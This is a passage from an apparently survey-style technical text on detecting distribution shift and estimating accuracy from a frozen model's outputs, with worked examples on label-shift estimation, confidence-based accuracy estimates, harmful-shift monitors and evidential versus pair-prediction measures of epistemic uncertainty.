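Averaging over many inputs can reveal a change in a model's outputs that is too small to help with a single input. Suppose a score has a standard deviation of 1 on both familiar and unfamiliar photographs, but its mean is 0.2 higher on the unfamiliar ones. The AUROC for telling a single unfamiliar photograph from a familiar one is about 0.56, barely better than guessing. But the average score of 400 independent photographs has a standard deviation (its *standard error*) of only 1/√400 = 0.05, so the shift moves that average by four standard errors. The AUROC for telling an unfamiliar batch of 400 from a familiar one is 0.998.

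The photographs have to be independent. Four hundred consecutive frames from one car show much the same street, so they may provide no more information than a few separate photographs.

A test on a batch can detect a change in the average output in either direction, so nobody needs to predict which way the outputs will move on unfamiliar data. This would have helped with Hornauer and colleagues' depth network, whose variances had an AUROC of 0.26 on synthetic streets. If the variances for familiar and synthetic images are normally distributed with equal spread, that AUROC corresponds to a gap of 0.9 standard deviations between their averages. The average over 20 synthetic images would then differ from the familiar average by about four standard errors.

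A batch of outputs, however large, can't reveal a shift that leaves the distribution of outputs unchanged. For example, the model f = x1 doesn't depend on x2, so its outputs can't reveal a shift in x2 alone.

### Testing for a shift

A *two-sample test* compares a model's outputs on new data with its outputs on familiar data. It calculates a *p-value*, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if both sets of outputs came from the same distribution. The test raises an alarm if the p-value is below a chosen level, usually 5%. When there is no shift, that level is the rate of false alarms.

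The *Kolmogorov–Smirnov test* compares the share of each set that lies below each possible value, and takes the largest gap between the two shares. It can detect changes that don't affect the average. For example, if the outputs of f = x1 run from 4 to 6 instead of from 0 to 10, their average is still 5, but none of them lies below 4, compared with 40% of the old outputs. The gap is therefore at least 0.4. With 20 outputs, a gap above 0.3 arises by chance less than 5% of the time, so a test that uses 0.3 as its threshold would always detect this change.

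Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, show when such a test can be fully reliable. They study *label shift*, in which the classes become more or less common but the examples within each class look the same as before. Their example is a pneumonia classifier that reports pneumonia in 0.1% of chest X-rays in summer and in 5% the following January. Suppose the training data include every class that now occurs, and the classifier's *confusion matrix*, the table of how often it gives each answer for each true class, is invertible. Then the distribution of its answers changes if and only if the distribution of true classes does. The classifier doesn't have to be accurate or calibrated.

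The same reasoning gives the new class frequencies. Suppose X-rays differ only in whether they show a shadow, and a classifier reports pneumonia whenever they do. Shadows appear in 80% of patients with pneumonia and 10% of those without. In summer 10% of patients have pneumonia, so the classifier flags 17% of X-rays and is right 89% of the time. In winter it flags 38%. If q is the new share of patients with pneumonia, then

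0.8q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.38,

which gives q = 0.4. The winter accuracy is therefore 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 86%, and nobody had to label a winter X-ray to find it.

In a test on handwritten digits, Lipton and colleagues removed some of the examples of one digit. Comparing the classifier's outputs detected the change more often than a leading test that compared the images themselves, and training the classifier further made detection more reliable.

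*Failing Loudly*, by Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), covers many more kinds of shift. They trained classifiers on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, then altered some or all of the test images in ten ways, including noise, rotation, adversarial changes and the removal of one class. They ran a separate Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on each of the ten class probabilities. Because running ten tests raises the chance of a false alarm, they required each to be significant at the 0.5% level instead of 5%. The table shows how often this method and three alternatives detected the shifts.

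| What the test used | 10 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class probabilities | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Predicted class only | 3% | 22% | 46% | 57% |
| Raw pixels | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| A new classifier trained to tell old images from new | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

By the data-processing bound, the pixels contain at least as much information about the shift as the probabilities. But a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so a test on each one has to reach a significance level of about 0.0016%, which rarely happens with a small batch. The classifier discards some information but leaves the rest in a form that a simple test can use.

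Detection rates varied widely between shifts. The test on class probabilities detected strong noise every time with 10,000 images, but weak noise only 10% of the time. It detected the removal of images from one class 7% of the time with 100 images and 70% with 10,000. When the batch contained only one class and some of its images were also distorted, the test detected the shift every time with just 20 images.

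### A detected shift may do no harm

A p-value measures how sure one can be that something changed, and with enough data one can be sure of even a trivial change. If the mean in the opening example moved by 0.02 instead of 0.2, a batch of 40,000 would again show a difference of four standard errors.

Rabanser and colleagues found two harmless shifts of this kind. In one, a classifier had learned to recognise a hundred objects from photographs of one side, and the new images showed the other side. The test correctly detected a difference, but the classifier was as accurate as before. The other shift was in MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, where the sixes lean slightly further to the right in the training set than in the test set. The p-value for this difference was below one in a billion, though researchers usually treat the two sets as samples from one distribution.

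A harmful shift can also go undetected. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that constructing a shift that leaves the reduced data unchanged is trivial, although they suspect that such shifts are very rare unless someone designs them. Their method for judging whether a shift is harmful requires labels. They train a classifier to tell old images from new, pick out the images that look most typical of the new data, and have a person label those. This required labels for between a thousandth and a hundredth of the images.

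### Estimating accuracy from confidence

Several methods try to estimate a classifier's accuracy on the new batch directly, using the maximum probability (the classifier's *confidence*) for each input.

- *Average confidence* takes the mean confidence on the batch as the estimate. This is right if the classifier is calibrated on the new data.
- *Difference of confidences*, which Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, proposed, starts from the accuracy on labelled familiar data and subtracts the fall in average confidence.
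- *Average thresholded confidence* (ATC), from Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, finds the threshold at which the share of familiar inputs above it equals the accuracy on them. The estimate is the share of new inputs above the same threshold.

Suppose a classifier labels ten familiar images with confidences of 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.92, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.76, 0.74 and 0.30, and gets eight of them right. On ten new images, its confidences are 0.98, 0.93, 0.88, 0.81, 0.77, 0.72, 0.66, 0.58, 0.52 and 0.45. Average confidence on the new images is 0.73, so the average confidence method estimates their accuracy at 73%. Average confidence on the familiar images was 0.818, which is 0.088 higher, so difference of confidences subtracts 8.8 points from the familiar accuracy of 80% and estimates about 71%. ATC can use a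 threshold of 0.75, because eight of the ten familiar images are above it, matching the 80% accuracy. Five of the new images are above 0.75, so ATC estimates 50%.

ATC can estimate accuracy without identifying the individual mistakes. One of the eight familiar images above the threshold may be misclassified, as long as one of the two below it is classified correctly. The estimate for the new batch is correct if the number of wrong answers above the threshold still equals the number of right answers below it.

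Guillory and colleagues estimated the accuracy of 12 types of ImageNet classifier on natural shifts such as sketches, artistic renditions and video frames. Assuming that accuracy had not changed gave an average error of 23 percentage points. Using average confidence as the estimate reduced the error to 9.2 points, and using difference of confidences reduced it to 7.2. The error fell to 5.0 points with a regression that learned from labelled synthetic distortions how far accuracy falls for a given fall in confidence. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs selected because a classifier got them wrong, average confidence was off by 48 points and the regression by 39.

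Garg and colleagues compared the methods on a wider range of data. Their table also includes a method that trains a second model on the same data and estimates the error rate as the share of inputs on which the two models disagree. The figures are average errors in percentage points. The classifiers had been recalibrated on familiar data, and this version of ATC uses entropy instead of the maximum probability.

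| New data | Average confidence | Difference of confidences | Disagreement | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New image collections for ImageNet classes | 6.0 | 5.8 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| Satellite images from other times and places | 12.8 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| Digits from other collections | 14.8 | 14.6 | 24.4 | 3.5 |
| Living things, with subgroups missing from training | 26.1 | 25.7 | 23.5 | 11.4 |

ATC was the best method in every row. In the last row, the classes were the same but their members were of new kinds, as when a classifier trained on some dog breeds is tested on others. ATC's estimates there were off by 11 points on average, so they aren't much use for deciding whether accuracy has fallen by 5 points.

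### Estimating accuracy from agreement

Earlier research had found that many models' accuracy on shifted data, plotted against their accuracy on familiar data, often falls close to a straight line. (The axes use the *probit* scale, which replaces each percentage with the matching point on a standard normal distribution, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1.) Finding that line requires labels from the shifted data. In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) found that agreement between pairs of neural networks, plotted the same way, often follows almost the same line, and measuring agreement requires no labels.

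Suppose two networks agree on 93% of familiar images and 84% of new ones, while another pair agree on 84% and 69%. On the probit scale, agreement falls from 1.5 to 1 for the first pair and from 1 to 0.5 for the second, so the line through these two points has a slope of 1 and lies 0.5 below the diagonal. A network with 90% accuracy on familiar images, or 1.28 on the probit scale, should then score 0.78 on the new ones, or 78% accuracy. The full method fits the line to many pairs and also uses each network's agreement with the others.

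A user can partly check the method's reliability without labels. For six of the eight shifts that Baek and colleagues examined most closely, accuracy and agreement both lay close to a line. Neither did on tissue slides from a new hospital (the Camelyon17 dataset) or wildlife photographs from new cameras, and the scattered agreement would have been a warning. The method's estimates were off by 0.3 to 4 points on datasets where the linear pattern held and by about 5 points on these two. On the slides, its error of 5.5 points was still much smaller than ATC's 11.9. On the wildlife photographs, average confidence did slightly better, with an error of 4.5 points against 5.0.

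Someone with a single downloaded model has no pairs to compare. Copies saved during one training run can stand in for independently trained networks, with errors of 2.2 and 3.6 points on two datasets, but developers don't always release such copies. The result also holds only for neural networks. For random forests and other older models, agreement sometimes followed a line, but not the same line as accuracy, and nobody has fully explained why neural networks are different.

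### Two winters with the same X-rays

The estimate of 86% for the pneumonia classifier's winter accuracy assumed label shift. Under covariate shift, the chance of pneumonia in patients with or without a shadow would instead be the same as in summer. Then 47% of patients with a shadow would have pneumonia, and 97.6% of those without one would not. If 38% of winter X-rays show a shadow, the accuracy would be 0.38 × 0.47 + 0.62 × 0.976 = 78%. The summer data and the unlabelled winter X-rays are the same in both cases. Any method that uses only these data gives the same estimate for both, so it must be wrong in at least one.

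Garg and colleagues prove in general that one can determine the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier only if the assumptions about the shift leave a single possible rule linking new inputs to labels. This holds even with perfect knowledge of the labelled familiar data and of the distribution of new inputs. If two rules remain possible, a classifier could follow one of them on the inputs where they differ. Its accuracy would then depend on which rule is true, and the unlabelled data don't show which. In this sense, estimating accuracy is as hard as finding the best possible classifier for the new data.

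The theorem doesn't make the methods useless, but each one depends on an assumption that the batch itself can't confirm.

| Method | What must hold on the new data | A shift that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Solving for class frequencies | Each class looks as it did before | A new strain of pneumonia that causes fainter shadows |
| Average confidence | Average confidence equals accuracy | Images selected to fool classifiers |
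| Difference of confidences | Confidence is too high or too low by the same amount as before | The same images |
| ATC | Mistakes above the threshold still balance correct answers below it | New subgroups that cause more confident mistakes |
| Disagreement | Two models disagree as often as one of them errs | Inputs that both models get wrong in the same way |
| Agreement line | Accuracy follows the same line as agreement | A change in how people assign the labels |

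Every method in the table fails on the last example. If a hospital adopts a stricter definition of pneumonia, the X-rays and the model's outputs stay the same while accuracy changes. Checking that agreement lies on a line wouldn't reveal the change either, because agreement doesn't depend on labels.

Garg and colleagues also analyse ATC in a small model with two features, one that always determines the label and one that is only correlated with it. ATC's accuracy estimate stays exact however much the correlation changes, but it is too high if the feature that determines the label covers a narrower range than before. This may be why ATC does well on many benchmarks but fails on some shifts.

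Researchers have since varied the assumptions. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) assumes that only the class frequencies and a few input features change, and proves that this is enough to determine accuracy. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that most work still makes strong assumptions about the source of the change, and considers population changes that coincide with faults in the data. In *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026), average confidence was more sensitive to changes in the mix of predicted classes than a method that uses the class frequencies from training as a fixed reference. Most of that method's errors were below 10 points, though it would presumably do worse if the true class frequencies moved far from those in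 training.

### Monitors for harmful shift

A user often needs only a decision about whether a model is still good enough. The *suitability filter*, which Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues (2025), in *Suitability Filter*, developed for classifiers, makes this decision from the outputs alone:

1. For each input, compute 12 scores from the logits and probabilities, such as the maximum probability, entropy and energy.
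2. Using labelled familiar data, fit a logistic regression that turns these scores into a probability that the answer is correct.
3. Average these probabilities over a familiar test set and over the user's unlabelled batch.
4. Test whether the second average is lower than the first by more than an accepted margin.

An ordinary shift test tends to pass small batches because its default assumption is that nothing has changed unless the data show otherwise. The suitability filter starts from the assumption that the model has become worse. It returns "suitable" if the data rule this out and "inconclusive" otherwise.

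With a margin of zero, the filter made the right decision for 92% of shifted batches of satellite images and approved only 1.8% of those on which accuracy had fallen. Across nearly 29,000 experiments on these images, it never approved a batch on which accuracy had fallen by more than 3 points. But the experiments reuse 46 groups of images and three trained models, so they amount to far fewer independent tests. Accuracy is also fairly easy to estimate on this dataset, where Baek and colleagues' estimates were off by only 1.3 points. Pouget and colleagues didn't report results on the tissue slides, where earlier methods did badly.

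The filter's guarantee against wrong approvals requires knowing how far off the estimated accuracy is on the new data, so Pouget and colleagues suggest labelling a small sample from time to time. If the estimate is 1 point too high on the test set and 4 points too high on the user's data, it understates the fall in accuracy by 3 points. To keep the true fall within 5 points, the filter must then allow an estimated fall of only 2. At an accuracy of 80%, labelling a hundred random inputs gives an estimate with a standard error of 4 points whatever the shift, which is better than any of the unlabelled methods did on the new subgroups.

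Other monitors use disagreement between predictions to detect harmful shifts. Detectron, as *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) describes it, trains a second model to contradict the deployed one on the new inputs, and raises an alarm if it succeeds much more often than it would on familiar data. The idea is that a model is hard to contradict on familiar data, so one that can easily be contradicted is probably guessing. D3M, a method that Nguyen, Shui and colleagues present in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (2025), avoids this extra training. Its classifier has a final layer that describes a range of plausible logits. D3M draws many sets of predictions from this range and records the highest rate at which any set disagrees with the classifier's usual answers.

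Nguyen and colleagues compared these monitors on three shifts that reduce accuracy. The table shows how often each monitor raised an alarm after 50 inputs, with a permitted false-alarm rate of 10%.

| Monitor | Heart patients, new hospitals | CIFAR-10, newly collected images | Tissue slides, new hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-sample test on outputs | 46% | 12% | 87% |
| Ensemble | 64% | 68% | 82% |
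| Detectron | 82% | 83% | 96% |
| D3M | 69% | 74% | 99% |

On the newly collected images, the two-sample test raised alarms barely more often than it would have on familiar data. The monitors based on disagreement did much better, but they need more than a frozen model's outputs. Detectron needs the original training data and a new model for each check, and D3M needs a model trained with its special final layer. D3M's results on heart patients varied greatly between repeated runs, with a standard deviation of 33 points.

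D3M also raised few alarms when a shift barely affected the model's performance. Nguyen and colleagues found this when they trained a model on hospital records from before 2018 to predict deaths, then applied it to later records. When they instead trained on patients aged 18 to 52 and then added older ones, performance fell clearly and all the monitors raised alarms.

A monitor that runs every day also needs a correction for repeated testing, because daily tests at the 5% level would produce about 18 false alarms a year even if nothing changed. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) therefore uses one continuing test of whether the average loss since deployment has risen too far above its normal level, and limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) replaces the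 true errors in such a test with estimated ones and adjusts the alarm threshold to allow for poor estimates. This controlled false alarms well on real datasets, but running the monitor for longer doesn't reveal errors that the estimator can't detect.

### Batches of numerical predictions

There is much less work on regression. *Estimating regression errors without ground truth values* (Tiittanen, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2019) presents a method for any regression model and reports that it helps detect when the relationship between inputs and labels has drifted. *Estimation of prediction error with known covariate shift* (2022) uses the inputs of a particular unlabelled test set to estimate losses on that set, such as the squared error.

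A network that predicts variances suggests a simpler approach, the counterpart of average confidence. If the variances are calibrated on the new data, their average equals the mean squared error. The counterpart of difference of confidences would be

estimated error = familiar squared error + (new average variance − familiar average variance).

In the earlier foggy city example, where fog became more common but no harder than before, both formulas would correctly give a mean squared error of 5. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of either formula on shifted data.

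The variances from Hornauer and colleagues' depth network were mostly lower on synthetic streets, so in such a test both formulas would probably have indicated that the predictions had become more accurate.

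## Is the signal in the outputs epistemic uncertainty?

Suppose Ana and Ben each estimate the chance that a coin will land heads. Ana has never seen the coin flipped. Ben has seen 10,000 flips, exactly half of them heads. Both say 50%, but Ben knows much more about the coin.

If each began by treating every possible chance of heads as equally likely, a Beta distribution, the two-class case of the Dirichlet distribution, describes what each now believes about that chance. Let a be one more than the number of heads seen, and b one more than the number of tails. Then Beta(a, b) has mean a/(a + b) and variance ab/[(a + b)²(a + b + 1)].

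| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Flips seen | 0 | 10,000 |
| Belief about the chance of heads | Beta(1, 1) | Beta(5001, 5001) |
| Stated chance of heads | 50% | 50% |
| Standard deviation of the belief | 0.289 | 0.005 |
| Central 95% of the belief | 2.5% to 97.5% | 49% to 51% |

If heads counts as 1 and tails as 0, the next flip has a variance of 0.25 for both Ana and Ben. By the law of total variance, ignorance accounts for 0.083 of that for Ana and 0.000025 for Ben, and the coin's randomness accounts for the rest.

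A single predicted distribution therefore isn't enough to determine epistemic uncertainty. An output-only estimator that receives "50%" has to treat Ana and Ben alike. Similarly, a depth network's standard deviation of 3 metres may come from fog or from a lack of training photographs.

The prediction would be enough to identify epistemic uncertainty if one knew how noisy the labels were. For example, if every coin had either two heads or two tails, a calibrated prediction of 50% would reflect only ignorance of which kind of coin it was.

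### Evidential networks

One response is to make the network output Ana's or Ben's whole belief instead of only its mean. An *evidential network* predicts the parameters of a distribution over possible answers, usually a Dirichlet distribution for classes. It learns to do this from ordinary training data, with one label per input.

Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, examined the losses that such networks minimise. The simplest version draws a probability θ from the predicted distribution Q and takes the average loss over these draws. For squared error, if Q has mean m and variance v, the average loss on a label y is

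(y − m)² + v.

Any spread in Q therefore adds to the loss. After one head and one tail, Beta(1, 1) has an average loss of 0.333, while a distribution that puts all its weight on 0.5 has an average loss of 0.25. A completely certain distribution has the lowest loss after two flips, just as it does after 10,000. Bengs and colleagues prove the same for every convex loss, including the logarithmic loss that most classifiers use.

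Developers therefore add a penalty, λ times the distance of Q from the uniform distribution. (The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence.) For the coin and the logarithmic loss, the best Q can be calculated exactly. If a share h of the flips were heads, it is

Beta(1 + h/λ, 1 + (1 − h)/λ).

This formula does not include the number of flips, so with λ = 0.01 and balanced flips it always gives Beta(51, 51), which has a standard deviation of 0.049. That is right for someone who has seen 100 balanced flips. The correct standard deviation is 0.224 for someone who has seen two, and 0.005 for Ben. By choosing λ, the developer has in effect chosen the amount of evidence.

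Bengs and colleagues set two minimum requirements: the reported uncertainty should shrink as data accumulate, and with unlimited data all the weight should end up on the true probability. They prove that the penalised losses fail if λ is too large or too small, but acknowledge that their proofs may not cover some values in between. In the coin example with logarithmic loss, every positive λ fails because the spread stays above zero. This agrees with *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (2024), which describes the epistemic uncertainties of evidential networks as unreliable because they don't vanish even with infinite data.

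Setting λ to one divided by the number of flips would give exactly the right belief, but the developer has to supply that number, and for photographs it isn't clear what it should be. A network normally sees each photograph once, so the evidence about one photograph consists of the labels on others, and how much those labels count depends on how similar we assume the photographs are.

### Why another loss wouldn't help

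For ordinary probabilities, some losses do make honesty the best policy. If Ben thinks a coin has an 80% chance of heads, his expected squared error is lowest when he says 80%. A loss is *strictly proper* if the honest report is always the single best one. In *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) ask whether any loss can do the same for whole beliefs. It can't, and the reason takes only four steps:

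1. Someone reports a belief R, sees one label, and receives a loss L(R, heads) or L(R, tails).
2. The person's real belief is Q, and the chance of heads averaged over Q is m.
3. The expected loss is therefore m · L(R, heads) + (1 − m) · L(R, tails).
4. This depends on Q only through m. Ana and Ben both have m = 0.5, so every possible report has the same expected loss for both of them. If Beta(1, 1) is the single best report for Ana, it is also the best for Ben, and he does better by hiding what he knows.

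The theorems in the 2023 paper are stronger. According to one of them, no loss that meets a certain condition is even *proper*, which requires only that no report has a lower expected loss than the honest one. This is too strong as stated, because for two classes the squared error of the mean reported probability meets the condition and is proper. But it gives Beta(1, 1) and Beta(5001, 5001) the same loss, so it doesn't help distinguish Ana from Ben.

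The four-step argument assumes that the loss compares one report with one label and that people with different beliefs can share the same mean. We can avoid its conclusion by computing the belief from a prior and the data, as Ana and Ben did, instead of learning to report it, or by collecting several labels for the same input. Bengs and colleagues think the first approach is unavoidable with ordinary data, and point out that the prior then influences the answer.

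### The same problem in regression

*Deep evidential regression*, which Amini and colleagues introduced in 2020, extends the idea to quantities such as depth. For each input the network outputs four numbers, γ, ν, α and β. The prediction is γ, and the variance has two parts:

noise = β/(α − 1), ignorance = β/[ν(α − 1)].

The likelihood of a label under this model depends on ν and β only through the combination β(1 + ν)/ν. Networks can therefore fit the labels equally well but divide the same variance differently, as these two settings with α = 2 show.

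| ν | β | Noise | Ignorance | Total variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

No amount of labelled data favours one row over the other, because the labels determine only the total variance. An added penalty, a constant times |y − γ| · (α + 2ν), determines how much of that variance counts as ignorance. For the same error, the penalty is three times as large in the bottom row, and it keeps falling as ν approaches zero, where all of the variance would count as ignorance.

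Meinert and colleagues had reported problems with evidential regression by 2022. *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues, 2024) extended the analysis to classification, regression and counts. They found difficulties with convergence and with identifiability (as in the table), and describe the resulting measures of epistemic uncertainty as relative, not absolute.

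### Predicting two answers

If Ana and Ben saw the coin land heads once, Ana would raise her probability of a second head from 1/2 to 2/3, and Ben would raise his only to 0.50005. So how much a first answer changes someone's prediction of a second one shows how much they didn't know.

Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, turn this into a training method. They collect two independent answers for each input and train a model to predict the pair. The model can use the first answer to predict the second, which they compare to a student peeking at someone else's work. Someone who already knows the true probabilities can't predict the second answer any better by seeing the first.

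Suppose a machine deals coins that all look alike. In one case, every coin is fair. In the other, half the coins land heads 90% of the time and the other half land heads 10% of the time. A calibrated model that can't tell the coins apart predicts the following.

| | All coins fair | Half at 90%, half at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Heads on one flip | 50% | 50% |
| Two heads | 25% | 41% |
| One head and one tail | 50% | 18% |
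| Two tails | 25% | 41% |
| Heads, given that the same coin just landed heads | 50% | 82% |

Single flips look the same in both cases, but pairs don't. For any one answer, Johnson and colleagues calculate

epistemic variance = P(answer) × [P(same answer again, given the first) − P(answer)].

The formula gives 0 for the fair coins and 0.5 × (0.82 − 0.5) = 0.16 for the others. The true chances of 0.9 and 0.1 are each 0.4 away from the prediction of 0.5, and 0.4² is 0.16. For Ana, it gives 0.5 × (2/3 − 1/2) = 1/12, which is the variance of Beta(1, 1).

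Their Theorem 3.2 shows that this always works. If a model's predictions of pairs are calibrated, so are its predictions of single answers, and the covariance between the two predicted answers equals the covariance of the true probabilities among inputs that the model treats alike. Conversely, each correct combination of single-answer predictions and covariances belongs to exactly one calibrated model of pairs. For a yes-or-no label, the variance of the true probability among these inputs is the grouping loss, which Perez-Lebel and colleagues could bound only from below.

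The variance also limits how wrong the predictions can be. For at least 95% of inputs with a variance of at most 0.0001, the predicted probability is within about 4.5 percentage points of the true one (√(0.0001/0.05) ≈ 0.045).

Johnson and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10H, in which at least 50 people labelled each of 10,000 small photographs. The model had to predict what share of people would choose each label, so the researchers could use the human labels to measure its actual error. They also made a harder version by adding classes and scrambling the central pixels. The table compares each method's average predicted variance with its average squared error, both summed over classes.

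| Method | Predicted, standard task | Actual, standard task | Predicted, harder task | Actual, harder task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p(1 − p) from a single prediction | 0.142 | 0.065 | 0.682 | 0.161 |
| Ensemble of eight | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Evidential network | 0.053 | 0.430 | 0.031 | 0.418 |
| Pair prediction, better of two designs | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

The formula p(1 − p) counts all disagreement between people as the model's ignorance, so its estimates are too high. The pair predictor's estimates are close to the actual errors on both tasks. On the harder task, the ensemble's error nearly tripled but its variance didn't change.

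The method can also distinguish what a language model hasn't learned from variation in wording. Johnson and colleagues trained a small language model on pairs of true statements about the digits of π. Asked about digit 2,506, which it had not learned, the model gave the answer "Sure, that's six" a probability of 0.8%. After it was shown that answer once, the probability rose to 3.2%. Dividing the first probability by the second gives a confidence of 25%. For a digit the model had learned, an unusual wording might also have a probability of 0.8%, but showing it that wording once would barely change the probability.

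For a calibrated model, the share of impossible answers is at most one minus the average confidence. This limit held for most answers in the experiment. But the confidence sometimes exceeded 1, which can't happen in a calibrated model. In rare cases it reached about 10,000 or more, mostly when the first answer was malformed and unlike anything in training.

This failure reflects the method's main limit on unfamiliar data, which is that its guarantees cover only inputs drawn from the same distribution as the training inputs. A model trained on pairs of flips from fair coins correctly learns an epistemic variance of zero. If it is then given coins that look the same but land heads 90% of the time, it still predicts a 50% chance of heads with an epistemic variance of zero.

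Depth estimation poses another difficulty, because the two answers have to be independent given the photograph. Two laser scans of the foggy street would agree almost perfectly, since they measure the same wall. A pair predictor trained on them would count the whole 3-metre scatter in depth as epistemic uncertainty, although no network could remove it using the photograph alone. Independent answers would have to come from different streets that produce the same photograph.

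### More than two labels

*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) generalises this approach from pairs to any number of labels. Its models predict a mixture of probability distributions. A model is *higher-order calibrated* if, among all inputs that receive the same prediction, the true label distributions occur in the predicted proportions. For the machine with two kinds of coin, the correct prediction is "half at 90%, half at 10%".

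If this holds, the model's estimate of noise equals the true noise averaged over the inputs that share the prediction. Its estimate of epistemic uncertainty equals the average distance (again the Kullback–Leibler divergence) between those inputs' true distributions and their mean. The result requires no assumptions about the data distribution, but it concerns only averages over groups, so it can't be used to determine which input in a group has which true distribution.

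The method can be added to a frozen classifier. Suppose the classifier gives many X-rays a 50% chance of needing a cast. Two doctors then assess each scan in a sample of these. If the doctors disagree on half of the scans, as two coin flips would, the scans are ambiguous. If they always agree, the scans are clear and the classifier is failing to tell which ones show a need for a cast. With only one opinion per scan, both cases would produce an even split.

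Two labels per input are enough to split variance into epistemic and aleatoric parts, but not enough to split entropy. A machine that deals 32% double-headed coins, 32% double-tailed coins and 36% fair ones has the same mean chance of heads (0.5) and epistemic variance (0.16) as the machine above, so two flips per coin can't distinguish them. But the average entropy of a flip, given the coin, is 0.47 bits for the first machine and 0.36 bits for the second. Because both mixtures are symmetrical, it takes four flips per coin to tell them apart. In general, k labels per input determine the first k moments of the mixture, and the remaining error in the estimated mixture shrinks in proportion to 1/√k.

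Ahdritz and colleagues' estimates of noise on CIFAR-10H became more accurate as they used more labels per image, with a clear gain beyond two. The images with the highest share of epistemic uncertainty were mostly unusual views or close crops that people recognised easily. The images with the highest share of noise were mostly blurred or ambiguous, and people disagreed about them.

Ahdritz and colleagues acknowledge that the labels can't be obtained for many tasks. For example, a patient's health outcome occurs only once. They leave open whether their method can be used for OOD detection.

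### Does ignorance vanish with unlimited data?

The methods above try to measure epistemic uncertainty. Li and colleagues argue that even a perfect measurement would not solve OOD detection. They describe epistemic uncertainty as a distribution over a model's weights, the *posterior*, which narrows as data accumulate. With unlimited in-distribution data, they argue, the posterior would narrow to a single setting of the weights and epistemic uncertainty would disappear. Unfamiliar inputs would still exist, so epistemic uncertainty and unfamiliarity must be different.

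They illustrate this with a classifier of airplanes, dogs and trucks. They trained one linear layer on the features of a frozen network and approximated the posterior over that layer's weights. As they added training data, the posterior narrowed and out-of-distribution detection got worse, approaching the performance of a single ordinary model.

But a posterior doesn't have to narrow where there are no data. Return to the rule y = x1 + 3·x2, with x2 always 0 in training. Suppose the model has the form y = w1·x1 + w2·x2, the labels have a noise variance of 1, and each weight starts with a normal prior of mean 0 and variance 1. The posterior variance of w2 is

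1 / (1 + sum of x2² over the training examples).

The sum is zero, so the variance is still 1 after a million examples. At x2 = 2, the epistemic variance of the prediction is 2² × 1 = 4, a standard deviation of 2, however much data arrive. The posterior correctly marks this region as unknown. (The actual error of 6 is three times as large, because the prior treated a coefficient of 3 as unlikely. The data can't correct that.)

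Li and colleagues' argument therefore holds only if the training data determine every weight that affects predictions outside the training range. This is likely when a few weights control the answer everywhere, as in their linear layer. If x2 had varied in training with a standard deviation of just 0.01, a million examples would reduce the variance of w2 to about 0.01, and the standard deviation of the prediction at x2 = 2 to 0.2. That confidence is justified if the relationship stays linear beyond the training range, but the model will be confident and wrong if it curves there.

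In flexible models too, uncertainty outside the range of the data may or may not collapse as data accumulates, depending on the prior. In a Gaussian process, the prior sets how strongly values at different inputs are correlated. Suppose the prior variance is 1 and the correlation between values a distance d apart is e⁻ᵈ. Then knowing the function perfectly up to x = 10 still leaves a variance of 1 − e⁻² = 0.86 at x = 11. The commonly used squared-exponential correlation, e^(−d²/2), instead allows only functions so smooth that knowing one perfectly on any interval determines it everywhere. With that prior, the variance at x = 11 does collapse to zero in the limit of perfect knowledge up to x = 10.

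So the reply to Li and colleagues holds under three conditions: the model family must include rules that agree on the training data and differ elsewhere, the prior must give those rules non-negligible weight, and the approximate posterior must preserve them. Even then, a weaker form of Li and colleagues' conclusion holds. If only x1 shifts, epistemic uncertainty is correctly low because the posterior over w1 is very narrow, but an OOD detector based on that uncertainty would miss the shift.

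None of this helps someone who has one frozen model, because it contains only one of the possible values of w2.

### Measuring ignorance or tracking it

Researchers also disagree about what a correct measurement would be, and three of their approaches can give opposite answers. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) treats epistemic uncertainty mainly as uncertainty about which model is the best in the family the learner can choose from. Lahlou and colleagues' excess risk instead measures the gap between the prediction and the best possible one. A third approach measures how much predictions would vary if someone repeated the data collection and training.

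| Definition | Ana, if the coin is in fact fair | A straight line fitted to unlimited data from a curve |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about the best model in the family | High | Zero |
| Excess risk | Zero | High where the line misses the curve |
| Variation between repetitions | Zero, because without data she always says 50% | Zero |

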